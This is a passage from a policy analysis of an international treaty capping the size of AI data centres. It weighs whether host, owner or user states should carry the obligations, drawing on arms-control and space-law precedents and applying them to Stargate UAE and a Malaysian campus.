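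Kenya's consent is not necessary, because if Kenya stayed out, it could neither build a very large site alone nor buy the chips for one from a treaty member that enforced the rules. The same is true of most countries. They would matter if the treaty went through the United Nations, where they could vote on it, or if enforcement became lax, because they might then host very large sites.

#### How the two powers could press others

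Scher and colleagues think a coalition that included the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, even some reluctant ones. They suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if those incentives aren't enough. Their plan also includes export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt any project aimed at superintelligence.

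The two powers already have groups they could work through. China could use WAICO and its offers of training and infrastructure. The United States could use Pax Silica, a pact it leads on supply chains for AI and chips, which India joined during the February summit, according to CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026). If both powers told their partners that chips would go only to treaty members, a state that refused to join would have nowhere else to buy enough for a giant site.

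But the rivalry between the United States and China gives other states some room to bargain. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that this competition may limit collusion and give India leverage. Each government might hesitate to punish a country it hoped to win as a customer. India would have less leverage if the two agreed on a cap, because it could no longer play one supplier against the other.

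Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China, so that it can change the rules quickly, and the council could expand later. Two members make sense if speed matters most, but such a small council would confirm the complaint of governments that have just asked for a UN institution. Early seats for India, the EU and South Korea would slow decisions somewhat but make it easier for those three to defend the treaty at home.

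### Compliance under pressure

A state can obey a cap without accepting it. If Brazil has no site above 1,300 MW in 2030 because nobody will sell it enough chips, its compliance doesn't show that it accepts the cap. Brazil's attitude would become clear only when it could exceed the cap at a reasonable cost.

States on the NPT's list of members have joined for different reasons. North Korea joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure, hoping to get reactors, but soon stopped expecting them. It later ran a secret weapons programme, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, decided it no longer wanted them as its political situation changed, and voluntarily dismantled them before joining in 1991.

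If a country passed a domestic law with penalties, admitted inspectors early, and promptly reported a breach by one of its own companies, those would be better signs that it accepted the cap on AI sites than its signature. A government that merely tolerated the cap would be more likely to sign and then delay each of these steps.

Pressure might be enough for the first few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would reach the current frontier in a couple of years, so the two would have to bring in or restrain others fairly soon. Control over chips should make that possible at first. By the 2030s, more countries may be able to make good AI chips, smugglers may have moved many chips, and better algorithms may have reduced the size of site needed. India is the most likely to test the treaty then, because it is large enough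 to bear sanctions and has spent decades outside a treaty it thought unfair.

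## Whether the host state or the owner's state would carry the obligations

The host state would have to carry most of the obligations under a facility cap, because only the host can let inspectors into a site and cut its power. If only host states had duties, a company could escape the cap by building in a country that had not joined the treaty. The owner's state would therefore also need a duty to stop its companies from owning or running a site above the cap anywhere in the world. The published AI treaty drafts mostly give states duties "within their jurisdiction" and don't settle which state that means when a site's owner is from another country.

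### What a state can order, and where

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a cap would not directly bind OpenAI or G42. Each member would have to pass a law forbidding companies to exceed the cap, and enforce it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's violation would not automatically count as the state's, but the state would be responsible for its own failures, such as never passing the law or ignoring a violation it knew about. A treaty can set a stricter standard, under which a state is in breach whenever a site in its territory exceeds the cap, however hard the state tried to prevent it.

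International law generally lets a state make rules for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals abroad. Its power to enforce those rules is much narrower. Congress could forbid American companies to run a site above 500 MW in Abu Dhabi, but American officials could not enter the site to check without the UAE's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

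Unless the treaty chose one test of a company's nationality, governments could argue for years about which state was "the owner's state". In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgium claimed that most of the shareholders were Belgian. American export rules are based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent instead.

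| Action | Host state | Owner's state | State that controls chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the site | Yes | Only if the host agrees | Only if the host agrees |
| Cut the power | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold new chips | It can block imports | It can forbid its company to install more | Yes |
| Switch off existing chips | Yes | It can order its company to do so | Only if the sale gave it that right |
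| Punish the company | Yes, through its local staff and property | Yes | It can refuse future sales |

The US government could use its export licences to stop Stargate UAE from growing, even without a treaty. It could also order OpenAI to stop using the chips already there, but G42 could then look for another customer.

### Rules in earlier treaties

#### Nuclear safeguards

Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for their inspection agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers nuclear material in peaceful activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". Ownership is not part of the test, so Brazil would have to account for uranium in a Brazilian reactor even if a foreign company owned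 it. "Control" here means control by the state, so a similar rule for AI might not make the United States accountable for chips that a private American company ran abroad.

When material moves between countries, the model also keeps the exporting state responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. The full text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the two states to agree on the point of transfer, and normally to notify the agency of large shipments two weeks before packing. A country does not become responsible merely because a shipment crosses its territory. Members could apply the same rule to shipments of AI chips, so that some government always had to account for them.

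The host state may reject individual inspectors, though the agency's board can take up repeated refusals. The host may also send officials to accompany inspectors if this causes no delay.

#### Chemical weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, bases members' duties on both territory and nationality. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention prohibits, such as making chemical weapons. It must also prevent such activity in any place it controls, and extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. This last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a member may punish its companies for what they do abroad but doesn't have to.

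The same wording in a facility cap would leave a large gap, because companies own the sites. An American engineer who helped run an oversized site in a non-member country would be committing a crime under U.S. law, but the engineer's employer might not be.

Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also been slow to pass national laws to carry it out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, stresses the importance of these laws because its inspections cover private chemical firms as well as government facilities. In July 2020, 23 years after the convention took effect, 119 members had laws covering all the initial measures and 39 had laws covering some of them, according to OPCW (2021). About 35 members had laws covering none of these measures. A cap on AI facilities would at first need good laws in far fewer countries,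 but a company choosing where to build would have reason to pick a country without them.

#### Conventional forces in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited heavy weapons by military bloc. A White House fact sheet from November 1999, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called that structure obsolete. That month, thirty states signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which limits individual countries instead. It sets a national ceiling on a state's own weapons anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, including weapons that belong to other members.

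An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. It could have stayed only if both ceilings had room and Germany agreed. Aircraft and helicopters had national ceilings but no territorial ones, probably because they can cross a border in minutes. Rented computing is similarly mobile, since a developer can move its work from Texas to Abu Dhabi without moving any chips.

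Two other provisions would be useful for AI sites. A state could normally raise its ceiling only if another state lowered its own by the same amount. A state that lost authority over some of its weapons remained bound by the treaty, which would matter for a site in a war zone. The adapted treaty also exempted weapons used only for research and development, but a similar exemption would defeat the purpose of a cap on AI.

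The adapted treaty never entered into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia ended its military presence in Moldova and Georgia, which Russia did not do. As a result, nobody has seen how well the two ceilings would work, although the dispute wasn't about them.

#### Space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 holds states responsible for what their private companies do in space. Article VI requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise those companies. This is much stricter than the general rule on state responsibility for private conduct.

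Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If the Emirati government bought a launch from Florida and the satellite fell on a house in Brazil, Brazil could claim against either the UAE or the United States. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, it could recover the whole sum from one of them and leave the two to divide the cost. Canada made a claim under that convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

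Joint liability is a good way to compensate a victim, but the other states in a cap agreement would mainly want an oversized site reduced. A right to claim money from the United States over a data hall in Abu Dhabi would not help anyone switch it off.

#### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, many of which were in other countries. Only the two owners signed it. The United States could promise to remove its missiles from Britain, but it could not promise Soviet inspectors the right to enter a British base.

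Three days later, Britain, Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a separate agreement with Washington. They agreed to "facilitate the implementation by the United States of America of its obligations", including the inspections (FCDO, 1991). Britain also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union. Lord Trefgarne, a British minister, told Parliament that both documents were international treaties (Hansard, 1988). Britain was therefore obliged directly to the Soviet Union, as well as to the United States, to give inspectors access.

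When the Soviet Union broke up, six of its twelve successor states under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had sites open to inspection. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one site each and, with the other parties' agreement, did not take part in the treaty's commission meetings or inspections, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A country that hosted a single large AI site might want a similarly limited role.

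This division of duties was simple because governments owned the missiles and could bring them home. An owner's state would need a law before it could order a private company to bring its equipment home.

#### The five rules applied to Abu Dhabi

The table shows what each government would have to do if a facility cap copied each of these rules, assuming that Oracle, an American company, owns the chips at Stargate UAE.

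| Rule | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Account for the chips and admit inspectors | Account for chips it exports until the UAE takes over |
| Chemical weapons | Stop any company from exceeding the cap there | Punish Americans who take part, but not necessarily Oracle |
| Adapted CFE | Consent to the site and fit it under a territorial ceiling | Fit it under a national ceiling |
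| Space | Pay for damage, as host | Supervise Oracle and pay for damage |
| INF | Admit inspectors | Keep the site within the limit |

### Stargate UAE under three rules

Suppose the United States and the UAE join a treaty with a uniform ceiling of 500 MW, and Stargate UAE reaches its planned 1,000 MW. If G42 owns the chips, as seems likely, the UAE is both the host and the owner's state, so it carries all the obligations under either a host-only or an owner-only rule. The choice of rule matters if Oracle owns the chips, or if G42 becomes an American company to keep its export privileges, because the owner's state would then be the United States.

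| Duty | Host only | Owner only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the site | UAE | United States | UAE declares the buildings and power, United States the chips |
| Count it toward a total, if the treaty has totals | UAE | United States | UAE's territorial total and the American national total |
| Admit inspectors | UAE | United States, with the UAE's consent | UAE |
| Order a reduction to 500 MW | UAE | United States | UAE orders the site, United States the company |
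| Answer for a breach | UAE | United States | Each for its own duty |

**Declaration.** The UAE can measure the site's power supply, but it might have to rely on the owner for information about the chips. The owner has their serial numbers, and the US government has export records. Inspectors could compare separate declarations from the two countries. For example, if the UAE reported two million H100e and American records showed that companies had shipped 2.5 million, inspectors would know to look for the other 500,000.

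The duty to count the site toward a national total matters only under a national freeze. The site had no known operating capacity in mid-November 2026, so a freeze on that date would give the UAE no allowance for it. If the site counted toward the American total instead, American companies would have to give up 1,000 MW elsewhere, nearly a quarter of the capacity of the five largest American sites. Under a shared rule, both countries would have to make room for the site within their national totals.

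If only the owner's state carried the obligations, the United States would have to give inspectors access to buildings in the UAE that it doesn't control. The UAE would first have to agree to admit them, in something like the INF basing agreement. Even then, the United States might object to Chinese inspectors near OpenAI's models. Nuclear safeguards let the host reject individual inspectors, and an owner's state would probably want the same right.

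To enforce a reduction, the UAE could order the operator to close five of the ten planned buildings and have the power supplier disconnect them if it refused. A foreign owner might demand compensation, depending on its contracts and any investment treaty. The United States could order Oracle to switch off the chips in those buildings or face fines, but that order might fail if Emirati authorities forbade the local staff to obey. If both governments gave the same order, Oracle could not cite one government's order as a reason to disobey the other's.

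About a million H100e could then be used elsewhere. Under the nuclear rule on transfers, the UAE would stay responsible for them until another host took over, so one of the two states would always have to declare them.

If Oracle secretly kept 700 MW running in breach of the cap, the UAE would be responsible for failing to stop it and the United States for failing to control its company. Each might blame the other and wait, so a deadline would help. For example, the host could have 30 days to bring the site below the cap. After that, the owner's state would have to order its company to shut the whole site, and suppliers would have to stop deliveries. A month is a long time if the site is being used for a dangerous training run, so the treaty would also need an emergency procedure.

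### If the host stays outside the treaty

If the UAE did not join, the treaty could not bind it. Under a host-only rule, no state would then have obligations for Stargate UAE, and the developers could still build the planned 5,000 MW campus. An owner-only rule would bind the United States if Oracle owned the chips, but it would bind no state if G42 owned them, which is more likely.

A duty on the user's state would still partly work. The United States would have to forbid OpenAI from using a site above the cap, and the site's developers would lose their main customer. Suppliers could stop sending chips, though the ones already there would keep running.

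Inspectors would need a separate agreement with the UAE. Taiwan offers a precedent, since it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, as Scher and colleagues point out. The United States could ask the UAE for a similar agreement as a condition of its chip licences.

### A site in Malaysia with Chinese users

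The owner of the chips at the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia is unknown. Suppose a Singaporean company owned them and a Chinese company rented them all. Malaysia would declare the site and admit inspectors, and Singapore would have the owner's duties. China would have no duties unless the treaty also covered users.

Under a 500 MW ceiling, this would do little harm, because the site is probably below the ceiling regardless of who uses it. Under a freeze, a Chinese company could rent up to 473 MW abroad without using any of China's allowance. Those 473 MW equal 84 percent of the combined capacity of the three known Chinese sites.

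Counting computing toward the user's state would close this gap but would be very hard. A site may have hundreds of customers, some of whom rent chips for only a week, and a Chinese company could rent through a Malaysian subsidiary. A duty to report large rentals seems more realistic than a national allowance for them. The new American rule on rented computing already gives data centers a strong reason to identify their large customers.

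### Double counting and ways to escape

The adapted CFE treaty could safely count one tank twice because it kept separate totals for territory and ownership. If each country has only one total, counting a site twice can allow new construction. Suppose a freeze began when Stargate UAE was complete, and credited its 1,000 MW to both the UAE as host and the United States as the owner's state. If Oracle then sold the chips to G42, the site would count only toward the UAE's total. American companies would have 1,000 MW of unused allowance and could build a second site in Texas.

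A site could also go unreported if Malaysia, as the host, assumed that the owner's state was reporting it while that state assumed Malaysia was. Making the host responsible by default would prevent this, since a site's location is much easier to establish than its owner. A floating data center on the high seas would be an exception because it would be outside any state's territory. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* covers material in a state's territory and on ships and aircraft under its jurisdiction. A cap could likewise treat the state where a ship or an orbiting data center is registered as its host.

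#### Moving to a non-member

A developer whose plans exceeded the cap might look for a country outside the treaty. Its home state could forbid it from owning a site above the cap anywhere. The developer might then have a local company buy the chips and rent them to it, so the law would also have to forbid the developer from operating or using such a site.

The company could next move its headquarters. That would be expensive for a company with American staff, investors and government contracts, but a developer that expected enormous profits from a larger site might consider it. Controls on chip sales would still affect the company after the move, as long as all the important suppliers were members.

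#### Changing the owner

If G42 came under American ownership, a freeze based on ownership would shift as much as 1,000 MW from the Emirati total to the American one. Members could handle this openly under the CFE procedure, which would let one state's ceiling rise only as another's fell and give all members 90 days' notice. The seller's state could remain responsible until the buyer's state confirmed that it had taken over, as with nuclear shipments.

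A developer could also set up a company in a country with spare allowance, put the chips in that company's name and lease them back. Counting chips toward the country of the owner's ultimate parent would prevent the simplest version of this, but it would work less well if the parent were an investment fund with partners in a dozen countries. A territorial limit would still apply whoever owned the fund, which is a good reason not to rely on ownership alone.

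### What the published AI treaty drafts assign

The draft by Scher and colleagues places the obligations mainly on host states. Each member would have 120 days to register clusters of more than 16 H100e "within their jurisdiction" and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The country where a suspected site is located would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect.

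The draft's twenty definitions do not include "jurisdiction". The United States has jurisdiction over Oracle as a company, and the UAE has jurisdiction over the data halls in Abu Dhabi. Both might have to register the same chips, or each might leave the job to the other. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links, but the draft doesn't require it to name their owner or user. Adding both would be an easy improvement.

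The rules on moving chips are clearer. A member would have to give 14 days' notice, and the sending and receiving states would coordinate the route, custody and receipt. The draft doesn't specify when responsibility passes from the sending state to the receiving state. It presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, but would let non-members rent monitored chips inside member states. Its commentary suggests banning those rentals too if necessary.

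Scher and colleagues, in their restrictions on research, consider a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for the activities under its own jurisdiction. That is close to the shared rule for Stargate UAE, but their articles on chips contain no equivalent.

The proposed voting rule would also give the United States and China unusual power over sites in other countries. As the first two members of the executive council, both would have to agree to any challenge inspection. The United States could therefore block an inspection of Stargate UAE, and China could block one at a Malaysian site with Chinese users. The UAE could reject particular inspectors but could not vote on whether an inspection took place. The larger of the permitted training runs in Abu Dhabi would need written approval from American and Chinese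 inspectors at the site.

A closely related draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's notes put large data centers under the oversight of an international agency and "the domestic government", which for a foreign-owned site most naturally means the host state's government. Scher and colleagues use a vaguer phrase, "the relevant parties", in the corresponding passage.

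*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti, does not divide duties between a host state and a foreign owner in its articles on general obligations, monitoring and national regulation. It would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of hardware and negotiate rules for investigators "within their borders", and both duties fit the host state. Each state would also have to regulate developers acting under its jurisdiction, a duty that could fall on the host, the developer's home state or both.

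This is unsurprising, because the drafts mainly limit training runs and most of the largest sites have been in their owners' countries. But a cap on sites would give companies a reason to own sites in other countries.

### Which duties fit which state

The following division would match each duty to a government that can carry it out:

- **The host** declares the site and its power supply, admits inspectors and brings the site below the cap.
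- **The owner's state** reports the chips and their ultimate owner. It also forbids its companies to own or operate a site above the cap anywhere, and punishes them if they do.
- **The user's state** forbids its companies to use such a site and collects reports on large rentals.
- **States that control chip exports** allow deliveries only to declared sites.

The host state's duty should be strict. A government can nearly always disconnect a large site, so it should be in breach if one keeps running above the cap after the deadline. The owner's state can't see inside a foreign building, so it should meet its duty by passing a proper law, supervising its companies and acting on evidence.

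A strict duty could be hard on a small host. If Kenya ever hosted the full gigawatt once planned at Olkaria, its power company might depend on the site's payments, and the government could find it very hard to disconnect the site. The government would need the owner's state to act at the same time, and perhaps would also need some compensation.

If more states hosted sites, more governments would also have to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that concentrating computing reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. A low cap that scattered American-owned sites across twenty countries would increase that number. They also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, which is a strong argument for giving the states that export chips duties of their own.

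Deciding whether the host state or the owner's state carries the obligations is much easier under a uniform ceiling than under a freeze. Under a freeze, every sale of chips between companies from different countries could reopen the argument about which country's allowance a site uses.

#### Duties for companies

Treaties rarely put duties directly on companies, but the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is one exception. Under it, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and needs a state to sponsor it. The company must obey the contract, and the sponsor must pass suitable laws and supervise the company. An international tribunal advised in 2011 that a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for the company's breach.

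Owners of large AI sites could sign similar contracts as a condition of buying chips. A contract could require an owner to keep records for inspectors, give notice before selling chips and shut down any capacity above the cap. It could take effect as soon as the owner signed, without waiting for a legislature. Congress, for example, did not pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, although the United States had ratified the treaty in April 1997.

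An international agency could not seize a building or arrest an executive, so it would have to rely on threatening to deny developers more chips. That threat should work on a developer that replaces its hardware every few years. It would be much weaker against one that thought its existing chips were enough to build superintelligence, and in that case the host state would have to cut the power.
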